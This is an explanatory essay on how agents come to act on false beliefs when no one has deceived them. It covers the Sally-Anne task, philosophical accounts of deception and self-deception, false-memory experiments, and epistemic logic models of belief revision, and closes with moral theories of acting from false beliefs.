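# Acting on False Beliefs When No One Has Deceived the Agent

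## What a false belief is and how it arises without a deceiver

A false belief is something untrue that an agent takes to be true. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, an AI system or the idealised decision-maker of economic theory. Agents often act on false beliefs when nobody has lied to them. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all studied such cases, but mostly in different terms, so a small example will help define the terms used here.

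Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, wants her marble, and looks in the basket. (Psychologists use the story to test whether children, and lately language models, can work out what someone with an outdated picture of the world will do.)

Sally looks in the basket because she wants her marble back and believes it is there. Explaining why she finds the basket empty requires a fact she doesn't know, that the marble is in the box. If Anne had put it in a drawer instead, Sally would still have looked in the basket. If Sally had seen Anne move it to the box, she would have looked in the box, even though her desire and the marble's location were the same. So her belief determines where she looks, and the marble's location determines whether she finds it there. Sally's *subjective model* is her own picture of the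 world, which she uses to predict what her actions will lead to. The *true model* is the actual relation between actions and outcomes. Looking in the basket yields a marble in her subjective model but nothing in the true model.

None of this makes Sally a bad reasoner. She watched the marble go into the basket, and marbles mostly stay where people put them.

She is also not uncertain. If she had thought the marble might be in either place, she would have had a reason to ask Anne or to check both. An uncertain agent can usually see that there is something to find out, but Sally cannot, because a false belief feels just like a true one to the person who has it. Unawareness is different from both. If Sally has never noticed the box, or has never considered that someone might move the marble, she has no belief about that, true or false. Unawareness and false belief often occur together, though.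 Sally may be wrong about the marble partly because she never considered that Anne might touch it.

False belief is harder to define when beliefs come in degrees. If Sally is 90 per cent confident that the marble is in the basket, and it is actually in the box, it isn't obvious that she believed anything false. A good forecaster who repeatedly gives a 90 per cent chance of rain should see a dry day about one time in ten. The simplest rule is probably that Sally has a false belief once she is confident enough to treat the matter as settled, though the threshold for that is partly a convention.

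### Deception and self-deception

*Misinformation* is false or misleading information, whatever the motives of the person who passes it on. The term describes the information itself, so an agent can encounter misinformation without believing it. Sally, by contrast, has a false belief although nobody in the story has said anything false.

*Deception* means intentionally causing another agent to hold a belief that the deceiver does not think is true. In *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) gives two conditions for deceptive communication as ordinarily understood. The communicator must believe the contrary of what she communicates, and she must intend the other person to form a false belief. He says only that these conditions appear true, because self-deception raises problems for both.

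Whether anyone deceived Sally therefore depends on why Anne moved the marble. Anne deceived her, without saying anything, if she moved it so that Sally would look in the wrong place, but not if she was just tidying up. Sally's evidence, her belief and her wasted trip to the basket are the same in both cases, so the false belief alone doesn't show whether anyone deceived her.

An honest mistake can also pass from one person to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Sam mishears a weather forecast and tells Joan that it will be sunny. Joan gets a false belief from Sam, but he believed what he told her and did not intend to mislead her, so by Van Leeuwen's conditions he did not deceive her. Some philosophers say that Sam deceived Joan unintentionally, because they take "to be deceived" to mean only believing something false. That sense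 would count Sally as deceived too, and would leave no separate word for what a liar does, which seems a good reason to keep to the intentional sense.

Self-deception is harder to classify because no second person is involved. Van Leeuwen's example is a businesswoman who has seen the signs that her business will fail and is intelligent enough to read them. But she wants the business to succeed and would be ashamed if it didn't, and she comes to believe that it will soon make a profit and even takes out a loan.

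The older account models self-deception on lying to somebody else. The self-deceiver intentionally gets herself to believe something while knowing, or truly believing, the opposite. One attraction of this account, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that it cleanly separates self-deception from mere error, which is accidental. But it also leads to two paradoxes. The *static* paradox is about her state of mind. As deceiver she believes that the business will fail, and as deceived she believes that it won't, but consciously believing both at once looks impossible. The *dynamic* paradox is about the process. To fool herself intentionally, she has to know her plan, and someone who knows the plan should not fall for it.

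Defenders of the older account have mostly replied by dividing the self. Some divide it over time. For example, an official destroys the records of her illegal conduct and plants false diary entries, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the diary and sincerely believes she is innocent. She never holds the contradictory beliefs at the same time, so the case seems coherent. But most self-deception happens faster than this. An academic can persuade herself that her article is excellent while she is reading an accurate rejection letter. Others divide the mind into parts, one of which deceives another. The deceiving part then needs its own goals, beliefs and knowledge. Mark Johnston objected that, taken literally, this makes the self-deceiver something like a victim of multiple personality.

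Alfred Mele gave up both the intention and the contradictory belief. In 2001 he proposed four conditions that are jointly sufficient for a person to be self-deceived in acquiring a belief that *p*. In slightly simplified wording:

1. The belief that *p* is false.
2. The person treats data that bear on *p*, or seem to, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the ordinary way and not through some freak chain of events.
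4. The data that the person has at the time support not-*p* better than *p*.

The businesswoman meets all four. She has the balance sheets and has heard the customers' complaints, but she misreads them because of what she wants. She never has to intend to fool herself, or believe at any level that the business will fail, so neither paradox arises.

Robert Audi objects that this account leaves out the tension in self-deception, where a person avows one thing while at some level knowing another. Partly in answer to critics, Mele added two further conditions in 2012. The person must consciously believe that there is a significant chance that *p* is false, and must reach the belief that *p* by reflective reasoning that she wrongly regards as properly directed. José Luis Bermúdez asked why wanting something to be true biases belief in some cases and not in others. Mele answers that it depends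 on how bad each of the two possible errors would be for the person. Josh loves a certain chocolate and would much rather be wrong in thinking that its farmers are well treated than wrong in thinking that they are exploited, so he guards harder against wrongly believing that they are exploited.

Philosophers still disagree about self-deception, but they mostly agree on what distinguishes it from honest error. Van Leeuwen reports that nearly all accept that a desire or emotion drives self-deception, and that the self-deceiver already has evidence that by her usual standards should have led her to the better-supported belief. Sally meets neither condition, because she had no wish for the marble to be in the basket rather than the box, and everything she had seen pointed to the basket. Wishful thinking and wilful ignorance fall between self-deception and honest error. In wishful thinking, a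 desire drives the belief, but the person typically has no compelling evidence against it. In wilful ignorance, the person avoids situations where such evidence might turn up.

The same false claim can arise in any of these ways. Van Leeuwen imagines Jeff, a candidate for office, who says his opponent's measures would damage public schools when they would probably help. Jeff may be lying, or he may have talked himself into the claim because he wanted something to attack. Or he may sincerely believe a credible-looking report that his campaign manager handed him just before the debate, in which case he spreads misinformation without deceiving anyone. Van Leeuwen thinks that even a sincere Jeff is to blame if he is dimly aware that his manager tends to slip him distorted documents and doesn't check, since checking is in his power.

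### What to call an error with no deceiver

No single term covers all the errors an agent makes without being deceived. Those that come from the agent's own perception, memory, inference or assumptions could be called "self-misinformation", but this is not an established term. Similar wording appears in memory research, where *The Impact of Emotion and Sex on Fabrication and False Memory Formation* describes experiments in which the misinformation is "self-generated by the participant". Elsewhere the usual terms are *mistaken belief* in philosophy, *misperception* in psychology and political science, and *misspecified model* in economics and statistics.

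A misspecified model is a set of hypotheses that does not contain the truth, so no amount of data can lead the agent to it. Sally's false belief is a milder problem. She can consider the hypothesis that the marble is in the box, and looking there would show her that it is true.

### Where such errors come from

Sally's belief was true when she formed it, but it became false when something changed without her seeing it. An old map or last month's price list can put an agent in the same position, even if its perception and reasoning are sound. Sam's belief was false from the start because he misheard an accurate forecast.

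In faulty inference, the agent has accurate evidence but draws the wrong conclusion from it. Van Leeuwen describes a drinker, Bob, who gets drunk most nights but treats the sober nights as the pattern and the drunken ones as exceptions, and concludes that he has no problem. Bob counts as self-deceived because the right sort of desire leads him to confuse the exceptions with the pattern. Similar errors can occur without such a desire. For example, a nurse who works only Friday nights may conclude from accurate observations that the ward is always busy.

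A false belief can come from a wrong assumption made before any evidence comes in. Suppose an engineer assumes that a sensor reports in Celsius when it reports in Fahrenheit. She can read every figure correctly, reason flawlessly, and still get the temperatures wrong. More readings won't help much if she interprets them all under the same assumption. For related reasons, some wrong models persist indefinitely despite continued learning.

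False beliefs can also come from sincere testimony that happens to be false, which is how Joan came to expect sunshine. She may have done nothing wrong in believing Sam, since people have to take most of what they know from others, and Sam appeared to have just heard the forecast.

In experiments, memory has produced false beliefs even in people who had the facts in front of them, or who knew at the time that they were making something up.

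Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza published the first experiment of the second sort in 1998. The review *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* (2023) describes the design. Children and adults watched a film clip and then answered questions about it. Some questions were about things that were not in the clip, such as what a thief had stolen when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while a control group answered only when they were sure. A week later everyone took a source-memory test, which had separate questions about whether they had talked about a detail the week before and whether they had seen it in the video. A person could therefore answer that she remembered talking about the stolen item but never saw it. Some participants instead remembered seeing details they had invented.

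Zaragoza and colleagues (2001), in *Interviewing Witnesses*, repeated the procedure with adults in face-to-face interviews. The interviewer confirmed some of the forced inventions as correct and responded to others with a neutral "O.K." A week later, participants had false memories of events they had knowingly made up, and confirmation made such memories more common.

These experiments are not pure cases of error without a deceiver. A question about what the thief took implies a theft, and an interviewer who confirms an invented answer is deliberately telling the participant something false. The neutral condition is more relevant here. The participant was still pressed to answer, but she supplied the details herself and knew at the time that they were guesses.

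*False Memory ≠ False Memory* reports a direct test of whether people who resist misleading suggestions are also less prone to memory errors that arise without them. The experimenters induced errors of the second kind with the DRM procedure, in which people study a list of related words (bed, rest, tired) and then remember a related word, such as sleep, that was not on it. They induced the other kind by giving participants misleading information after an event. Both effects were strong, but the experimenters found no significant relation between them. Earlier results were mixed, so the question isn't settled, but this finding counts against treating a person's resistance to suggestion as a sign that her memory is generally reliable.

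Both of those procedures are designed to induce errors. In a more striking case, people receive only accurate information. Coronel, Poulsen and Sweitzer (2020; first published online in 2019), in *Investigating the Generation and Spread of Numerical Misinformation*, studied how people remember true statistics that clash with their expectations. The design details and figures below come from Ohio State University's *You create your own false information, study finds* (2019).

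The researchers gave 110 participants short written descriptions of four social issues, each with numbers in it. Pre-tests had shown that the true numbers fitted what many people expected on two of the issues and went against expectations on the other two. For instance, most people correctly believed that more Americans supported same-sex marriage than opposed it. But the number of Mexican immigrants in the United States fell from 12.8 million to 11.7 million between 2007 and 2014, while most people believed it had grown. After participants had read the descriptions, the researchers asked them, without warning, to write down the numbers from memory.

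On the issues that matched expectation, participants usually put the larger number on the correct side. On the others, they were much more likely to put the numbers in the order that people expected. Some remembered 11.7 and 12.8 exactly but swapped the years, which suggests that they had retained the figures and that expectation had filled in which figure belonged to which year. Inattention is not a good explanation, because participants made these errors despite paying extra attention to the surprising numbers. Eye tracking showed them looking back and forth between those numbers, which they generally did not do otherwise.

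It is less clear how far this shows people bending facts to fit their *own* beliefs, because the researchers did not measure what each participant believed beforehand and relied on the pre-tests for what people in general expected. Coronel also acknowledged that participants might have remembered the numbers better if the descriptions had explained why they differed from what people expected. Still, the participants came away with a false belief after reading a true statement, and nobody had misled them about the figures.

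In a second study, people passed figures along a chain, as in the children's game of telephone. The first person in each chain saw the true immigration figures and wrote them down from memory. The next person saw only what the first had written, and so on. On average, the first person recalled a fall of about 1.1 million as a rise of 900,000. By the end of the chain, the average reported rise was about 4.6 million.

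| | Change in the number of Mexican immigrants, 2007 to 2014 |
|---|---|
| True figures | fall of about 1.1 million |
| First person's recollection (average) | rise of 900,000 |
| End of the chain (average) | rise of about 4.6 million |

The first person moved the figure by about 2 million, and the people after that by a further 3.7 million, even though on average the numbers they received already ran in the expected direction. Correction towards what people expect would not obviously produce that further shift. Random errors may have compounded from person to person, and since these are averages, a few very large errors could account for part of the growth. Everyone after the first person was in both Joan's position and Sam's, because they took a wrong number from someone who had reported it in good faith and then added an error of their own. Coronel and his colleagues acknowledged that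 the set-up left out features of real conversation that might have limited the spread. In ordinary life, for example, a listener can ask where a figure comes from.

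## Describing a false belief in logic

Most people can keep in their heads both where the marble is and where Sally thinks it is. This gets harder when Anne's belief about Sally's belief also matters, and for such cases logicians use a notation that goes back to Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962).

### Worlds and arrows

A *possible world* is one complete way the relevant facts could be. The Sally-Anne story needs only the basket world, where the marble is in the basket, and the box world, where it is in the box. For each agent, arrows lead from each world to the worlds she would consider possible if she were in it. The agent believes *p* in a world if *p* holds in every world her arrows reach from there.

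After Anne moves the marble, the box world is actual, but Sally's only arrow from it leads to the basket world, so she believes the marble is in the basket. If she were uncertain, she would also have an arrow from the box world to itself. An agent with an arrow from the actual world to itself cannot believe anything false, because whatever she believes must hold in that world too. So an agent with even one false belief has ruled out the actual world.

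Unawareness is harder to model. The marble has a definite location in every possible world, so even an agent who has never thought about the box is represented as either having an opinion about it or being in doubt.

The standard logic of belief, *KD45*, is named after four axioms. In the table, B means "the agent believes that", → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not".

| Axiom | In symbols | In words | Condition on the arrows |
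|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(p → q) → (Bp → Bq) | An agent who believes *p*, and believes that *p* implies *q*, believes *q* | None |
| D | Bp → ¬B¬p | An agent never believes both a claim and its negation | At least one arrow leaves every world |
| 4 | Bp → BBp | An agent who believes something believes that she believes it | If arrows lead from *w* to *v* and from *v* to *u*, one leads from *w* to *u* |
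| 5 | ¬Bp → B¬Bp | An agent who does not believe something believes that she does not | If arrows lead from *w* to *v* and from *w* to *u*, one leads from *v* to *u* |

There is also a rule by which the agent believes every logical truth.

The logic of knowledge has a further axiom, T, which in the same symbols is Bp → p: whatever the agent believes is true. It requires an arrow from every world to itself, which is exactly the arrow that Sally lacks. Without T, she can have one arrow from the box world to the basket world and another from the basket world to itself, and this satisfies all four axioms in the table. As Bolander, in *Seeing is Believing* (2018), points out, Hintikka made this the only difference between knowledge and belief. (Hintikka's own conditions for belief did not include axiom 5.)

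A KD45 agent can be wrong about marbles, but, oddly, she believes that each of her beliefs is true. Axiom 5 gives every world she considers possible an arrow to itself, so whatever she believes in such a world is true there. Her confidence fits the fact that a false belief feels like a true one, but it rules out an author who believes every sentence in her book and also believes that some of them must be wrong.

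A KD45 agent also cannot be wrong about her own beliefs. Belardinelli and Zhang (2026), in *Belief Contraction in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, object to axiom 4 for this reason. They describe an employer who professes to believe in gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. Axiom 4 rules out one way to describe him, namely that he believes candidates of that gender are better qualified but falsely believes that he doesn't believe it.

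The most common objection is that K and the rule for logical truths together imply that the agent believes everything that follows from her beliefs. Logicians call this *logical omniscience*, and no human has it.

### The Sally-Anne story, event by event

A diagram of worlds and arrows describes a single moment. *Dynamic epistemic logic* adds a way to calculate the next diagram when something happens, and Bolander uses it to work through the Sally-Anne story.

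Each event has a *precondition*, which must be true for the event to occur, and a *postcondition*, which the event makes true. Events also have arrows, which show what each agent takes to be happening. The new diagram comes from three rules, together called the *product update*:

1. Pair every world with every event whose precondition holds in it. Each pair is a world in the new diagram.
2. In each pair, change the facts that the event changes and leave the rest alone.
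3. Draw an agent's arrow from one pair to another if she has an arrow between the two worlds and also between the two events.

The story begins with one world, since Sally and Anne both see everything. Sally puts the marble in the basket and then leaves. Each of these is a single event that both of them observe, so there is still one world. At this point they both correctly believe that the marble is in the basket.

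Describing Anne's move takes two events. The first, which actually occurs, is the move itself. It makes "the marble is in the basket" false and "the marble is in the box" true. In the second event, nothing happens. Anne's arrow from the first event leads back to that event, because she knows what she is doing. Sally's arrow from the first event leads to the second.

By the first two rules, the basket world paired with the move becomes a box world, while the basket world paired with nothing stays as it was. The third rule gives these arrows:

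| From this world | Anne's arrow leads to | Sally's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Box world (actual) | Box world | Basket world |
| Basket world | Basket world | Basket world |

Sally's return doesn't change the arrows, because she hasn't yet looked in the basket.

With Bₛ for "Sally believes that" and Bₐ for "Anne believes that", the first row of the table gives Bₛ basket, a false belief, and Bₐ box, a true one. Finding a second-order belief means following two arrows in turn. Anne's arrow from the actual world leads back to the box world, and Sally's arrow from there leads to the basket world. This gives Bₐ Bₛ basket, meaning Anne correctly believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket. Following Sally's arrow first and then Anne's also ends in the basket world, which gives Bₛ Bₐ basket. Sally wrongly believes that Anne also believes the marble is in the basket, and this mistake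 comes from the same unseen event as her false belief about the marble.

Bolander himself finds a flaw in this version. Suppose Sally never leaves the room and watches Anne move the marble. Leaving her exit and return out of the calculation changes nothing, so the result is still that she believes the marble is in the basket. This happens because whoever drew the arrows for Anne's move assumed that Sally misses it, and so had already worked out what she would believe.

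Bolander fixes this by making the arrows conditional. He adds statements of the form "Sally sees Anne" to the facts of each world. If Sally sees Anne, her arrow from the move leads back to the move, and otherwise it leads to the event where nothing happens. When Sally leaves the room, "Sally sees Anne" becomes false, so the same description of the move gives the right answer in both stories. Two events are enough for any number of agents, whereas by Bolander's count an ordinary event model would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events for *n* agents, or 513 for ten.

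Bolander also uses the conditional arrows to model a harder story, the second-order chocolate task. John puts a chocolate bar in a drawer and leaves the room. He then peeks through the window and sees Mary move the chocolate to a box, but she doesn't notice him. Both know where the chocolate is, but Mary falsely believes that John thinks it is in the drawer. Bolander derives this with the same two-event action he used for the marble. He also proves that no ordinary event model with two events could have produced this result from John's and Mary's beliefs just before the move. Such a model would need a third event, and its arrows would already contain the whole pattern of false belief that the calculation was supposed to derive.

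Someone still has to translate the story into actions, a step Bolander admits he has not fully automated. But the method is practical enough that Dissing and Bolander (2020) built it into a humanoid robot in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*. Buckingham et al. (2024) offer an alternative, solving the second-order task in a different formal language for describing actions.

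### Reasoning from where Sally stands

Bolander's diagrams show the whole situation from outside. Braüner (2013), in *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks*, instead formalises what a person does when she puts herself in Sally's place. He uses *hybrid logic*, which has names for particular points of view. One of its rules allows a reasoner to move to a named point of view, draw conclusions there, and bring them back as statements about that point of view. Here the point of view is Sally's, and the proof runs as follows:

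1. At the earlier time, Sally saw that the marble was in the basket.
2. She believes what she sees, so at that time she believed that it was in the basket.
3. At the later time she has no belief to the contrary, so she deduces that it is still there.
4. She believes what she deduces, so she now believes that it is in the basket.

Steps 3 and 4 rest on what Braüner calls a *principle of inertia*: a belief persists unless the person comes to believe the contrary.

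Braüner's proof establishes what Sally believes, but it doesn't include the marble's real location, which is needed to conclude that she is wrong. Bolander's diagram includes both her belief and the real location. However, Braüner's proof shows more clearly the assumption that misleads Sally, which is that things stay put when she isn't looking. That assumption is easy to miss in Bolander's version because it is part of the event where nothing happens.

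Braüner's belief operator also avoids logical omniscience, since Sally believes only what follows from his few rules. But he has to add the premise that she has no contrary belief, while in Bolander's improved version the premise follows from her not seeing Anne.

Another attraction of Braüner's approach is that it shows that, logically at least, recognising one's own past false belief is the same task as recognising someone else's. His example is a test in which a child sees a closed Smarties tube, guesses that it contains Smarties, and then finds out that it contains pencils. The tester may ask what the child's mother would think was inside, or what the child himself thought before the tube was opened. Braüner gives the same proof for both questions and changes only what the symbols stand for. The named point of view is the mother's in one case and the child's at an earlier time in the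 other.

### When Sally looks in the basket

So far Sally has only acquired a false belief. The simple method breaks down when she looks in the basket and finds it empty.

Looking is an event with the precondition that the marble is not in the basket. The first rule of the product update therefore keeps the box world and removes the basket world. Sally's only arrow led to the basket world, so now she has none. She believes *p* if *p* holds in every world her arrows reach, which is trivially true for any *p* when they reach no worlds. She therefore believes that the marble is in the box, that it is in the basket, and that there was never any marble, which violates axiom D.

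Deleting arrows while keeping all the worlds does not help. *True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies such a logic, in which an announcement removes every arrow that leads to a world where the announcement is false. The announcement would remove Sally's only arrow, and she would again believe everything. The same happens to any agent who accepts news she had ruled out completely.

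Bolander knows about the problem and avoids it by leaving out announcements. The actions he uses have no preconditions, so they never delete a world. His system can therefore describe how Sally forms her false belief, but not how she corrects it by looking.

Real people who find an empty basket are surprised, and then change their minds. To represent this, logicians use *plausibility models*, which rank the worlds that an agent's information leaves open. The agent believes whatever is true in the worlds she ranks highest. After the move, Sally's information leaves both worlds open, and she ranks the basket world first, so she still has her false belief. Anne saw the move, so her information leaves only the box world open. When Sally looks, the basket world disappears as before, but this time the box world remains and ranks highest, so she now believes, without contradiction, that the marble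 is in the box.

Weaker evidence calls for an update that reorders the possible worlds without removing any. Suppose Anne tells Sally that the marble is in the box, and Sally trusts her but can imagine her joking. In Belardinelli and Zhang's account, the update has two possible events, one in which Anne is right and one in which she is wrong, and Sally finds the first more plausible. The update ranks each world-event pair by the plausibility of its event, and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties. The box world is paired with the more plausible event, so it moves to the top. The basket world stays in the model in second place, since Anne may have been joking.

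A plausibility ranking can correct Sally's false belief only if the model included the true possibility from the start. If the marble is in a drawer but the model contains only the basket and box worlds, Sally will again have no worlds left after she looks in both places.

### Giving up a belief without replacing it

Sometimes the right response to new evidence is to stop believing something without coming to believe the opposite. Logicians call this *contraction*. For example, someone may tell Sally only that the marble *might* not be in the basket. If she takes this seriously, she should suspend judgement. In a plausibility model, the two worlds should then be equally plausible.

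Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no plausibility update can bring this about. When each world is paired with one event, the world with the strictly more plausible event ranks first. If the events tie, the old ranking decides and puts the basket world first, so the worlds do not tie in either case. More elaborate updates can make several copies of each world, but the proof shows that a tie would then require every copy of the box world to have another copy ranked strictly above it, without end, which the definition of a plausibility ranking rules out.

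This approach therefore goes back to ordinary arrows and adds some. When someone announces that *p* might be false, an agent who believes *p* gets new arrows to every world where *p* is false. An agent who already considered that possible is unaffected. In the Sally-Anne model, Sally keeps her arrow to the basket world and gains one from the box world to itself, so she now considers both places possible. Anne already believes that the marble is not in the basket, so her arrow from the actual world doesn't change.

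The traditional standard for such operations is AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, which lists properties that contraction should have. Belardinelli and Zhang's operation has several of them when the beliefs concern plain facts. The agent loses the belief and gains no new ones. The operation never makes her beliefs inconsistent, since it only adds arrows. But adding the lost belief back doesn't always restore the original state. Beliefs about beliefs also behave differently, because once Sally suspends judgement, she gains the belief that she doesn't believe the marble is in the basket.

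Their oddest case is a warning about a false belief. In the marble example, this would be someone telling Sally, "You might be wrong in thinking that it's in the basket." The warning is apt because she is wrong. But once she accepts it, she stops thinking that the marble is in the basket, so she no longer has the false belief and correctly believes that she doesn't have it.

The operation is rather blunt, though, because it adds *every* world where the belief is false. Suppose the model also covers the weather, and Sally believes that it is dry outside. Some of the worlds where the marble is not in the basket are rainy. She gains arrows to those too, so a remark about the marble makes her doubt the weather. A plausibility ranking could have kept the rainy worlds less plausible than the dry ones.

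### How hard the calculation gets

The Sally-Anne story needs two worlds, but longer stories can need far more. In *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind*, van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2016) asked how the amount of computation grows. Their problem is to decide, given a starting diagram and a series of actions, whether a statement such as "Anne believes that Sally believes the marble is in the basket" is true after those actions.

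They proved that this problem is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Computer scientists generally believe that such problems have no efficient solution.

They then looked for restrictions that would make the problem manageable, such as fewer agents, fewer basic facts or shallower nesting of beliefs. Most combinations did not help. Even when the statement involves only first-order beliefs, the problem is *NP-hard*, so an efficient method for solving it would also give efficient methods for a large family of problems that have no known ones. The only restriction they found that works is keeping both the number of actions and the number of events per action small; limiting just one of them is not enough. The time needed is then at most about *eᵘ* multiplied by a polynomial in the size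 of the input, where *e* is the largest number of events in any action and *u* is the number of actions. With two events per action, ten actions can multiply the number of worlds by 1,024, and thirty by more than a billion.

Once the final diagram exists, checking even a deeply nested statement ("I think that you think that I think …") is quick relative to the size of the diagram, contrary to the common idea that nesting makes such reasoning intractable. The hard part is building the diagram when many things have happened and different agents may have missed different ones. An AI system tracking many agents' beliefs would therefore benefit from keeping the history short, discarding worlds that no longer matter, or accepting approximate answers. These are worst-case results, however, and many ordinary stories may be much easier. Bolander's formalisations never needed more than four events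 in an action, although van de Pol and colleagues suggest that this may only be because experimental tasks are so simple. Planning is harder still, because in unrestricted dynamic epistemic logic no algorithm can always determine whether some series of actions would produce a given pattern of beliefs.

People do struggle with nesting, but perhaps for other reasons, such as limited working memory. According to earlier research cited in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020), adults may reliably manage up to four levels.

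Experiments with 802 participants suggest that people misjudge how far they can rely on a few levels of "I know that you know". In the game, two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only her own arrival time, and each chooses between the canteen and her office. They do best if they both go to the canteen, but only if both arrive before nine, and they pay a heavy penalty if they choose differently. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both of them are early enough. But her colleague may have arrived at 8:50, and would then have to consider that the other person might have arrived at 9:00 and gone straight to her office. Someone who arrives at 8:30 has the same worry one level further up, because her colleague may have arrived at 8:40. Participants kept trying to meet in the canteen even at the shallowest levels, despite the penalties, as if "we both know" already meant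 that everyone knew that everyone knew, without limit.

### Logic or probability

Probability theory can also describe Sally's beliefs. Suppose she gives the basket a probability of 0.95 and the box 0.05. When she finds the basket empty, she updates on that evidence, and the probability of the box rises to 1. She needs no separate plausibility ranking, because the 0.05 already represents the box as possible but less likely. The earlier problem returns only if she had given the box a probability of exactly zero. The updating rule would then require her to divide zero by zero, much as the missing arrow left her with no worlds.

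Probabilities can also show whether Sally is fairly sure or almost certain, whereas an arrow can only be present or absent.

But probabilities make it less clear what she believes. If she counts as believing any claim to which she gives a probability above 0.9, she can believe ten independent claims at 0.95 each and yet give only about a 60 per cent chance that all ten are true. She then believes each claim but not their conjunction, which KD45 does not allow. Suspended judgement is also awkward to represent. The remark that the marble might not be in the basket gives Sally a reason to consider both places, but it doesn't give her the probabilities that the model requires. Nested beliefs require even more numbers, because each agent needs probabilities for where the marble is, for the other agent's probabilities, and so on.

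Worlds and arrows are usually the simpler tool for describing who believes what about whom. But they do not represent how likely Sally was to be wrong or how bad a wasted trip would be for her, so they cannot show whether she should have checked the box before setting off for the basket.

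## Judging a decision made from a false belief and calculating its cost

In his 1979 essay *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it.

It would be very odd to say that a man who wants gin has a reason to drink petrol because he believes it is gin. Williams's rule is that a desire gives no reason to act if it depends on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong in thinking that the act would satisfy it. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle depends on a false belief, and drinking it will not satisfy his desire for gin. If he does drink it, his desire and his belief explain why, just as they would if the bottle held gin. But Williams thinks reasons have to do with what an agent would decide by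 deliberating properly, and not only with why he acted. If the man learned what was in the bottle, he would realise that he had only thought he had a reason to drink it.

Williams adds that the man acts rationally relative to his false belief. A person can therefore be rational in doing something he has no reason to do. Some philosophers disagree, arguing that what a person can find out is as much a part of his circumstances as what is in the bottle. On their view, if the man could not have found out that it was petrol, he did have a reason to drink it.

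### By the facts, the evidence or the agent's beliefs

Derek Parfit, in *On What Matters* (2011), kept both verdicts by defining several senses of "wrong". An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the morally relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong supposing that the agent's own beliefs about those facts were true. For the *evidence-relative* sense, the supposition is that the agent believed what the available evidence gives decisive reason to believe, and that those beliefs were true. The Philosophers' Magazine's *not knowing everything that matters* quotes these definitions and describes several cases about a baby with a poisoned sweet, in which the verdicts differ:

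| What the person does | By the facts | By the evidence | By the person's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snatches the sweet for fun, with no sign that it is poisonous | Not wrong (it saves the baby) | Wrong | Wrong |
| Kindly leaves the baby its sweet, with no sign that it is poisonous | Wrong | Not wrong | Not wrong |
| Leaves the baby a sweet marked "poisonous to infants", without realising what the label implies | Wrong | Wrong | Not wrong |

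Parfit wanted to use all three senses. Other philosophers think that one of them settles what a person ought to do.

G. E. Moore defended the fact-relative standard in 1912, as Peter Graham has more recently. The standard is attractive because someone who asks what she ought to do usually wants to know about the world, not about her own state of mind. Frank Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs is probably the best objection. One drug will partly cure her patient. Of the other two, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which is which. By the fact-relative standard, the partial cure is certainly wrong, since another drug would cure him completely. Yet prescribing anything else would be reckless. Graham replies that a conscientious person will accept a minor wrong to avoid risking a terrible one. That seems a fair description of a good doctor,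 but it means that she has to decide by something other than the fact-relative standard.

By the evidence-relative standard, which Michael Zimmerman defends, the doctor ought to prescribe the partial cure. But suppose a colleague who has seen the laboratory results tells her that she ought to prescribe the second drug. The doctor's evidence until then favoured the partial cure, so the standard seems to make the colleague's advice false, though it was obviously right. Defenders can reply that the advice changes the doctor's evidence, so it is true by the time she can act on it. This works well enough for advice that arrives in time, but it is less clear what evidence counts as "available" when nobody has passed it on, or when it is printed on the back of a bottle that the man hasn't turned round.

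H. A. Prichard argued for the belief-relative standard in 1932, reasoning that if duties depended on unknown facts, people could hardly ever know their duties. An obvious objection is that the standard excuses careless people, such as the person who sees the warning on the sweet and fails to draw the conclusion. A defender can reply that this person did wrong earlier, in how he formed his belief, and not in leaving the sweet. The defender must then explain when a person is to blame for what he believes.

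### When a false belief excuses

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes John, who presses a button on the wall of a fitness centre. In one version, he thinks the button is a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Judged by the facts, John has done something wrong, but he seems to have an excuse because he didn't know what he was doing.

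Most philosophers think the excuse fails if John is to blame for not knowing. He may have thrown away the instruction booklet unread when he was hired, or ignored a sign above the button. Holly Smith calls such an act or omission a *benighting act*, because it leaves the person ignorant of something that matters later.

Zimmerman, and later Gideon Rosen, developed this into an argument that very few people are to blame for what they do in ignorance. People can't simply decide what to believe, so John is to blame for his false belief only if he is to blame for an earlier act that led to it, such as throwing away the booklet. He is to blame for that act only if he knew at the time that it was wrong and might leave him ignorant of something important. If he didn't know, he is excused for that too, unless he is to blame for a still earlier act that led to his not knowing. John is therefore to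 blame only if one of these acts was something he did while consciously believing that he shouldn't. People rarely throw away a booklet while believing that, so if the argument is right, most blame for honest mistakes would be unjustified.

Most philosophers find this hard to accept, but they disagree about which step to reject. The smallest change is to say that the belief need not be conscious. John may know that he should read safety instructions even if he isn't thinking of it when he throws them away. William FitzPatrick goes further and says that people are to blame for ignorance that results from vices such as arrogance, laziness or incuriosity, even if they don't see these as vices. Neil Levy objects that someone who sees nothing wrong with his arrogance has no reason, from his own point of view, to correct it, so we can't reasonably expect him to.

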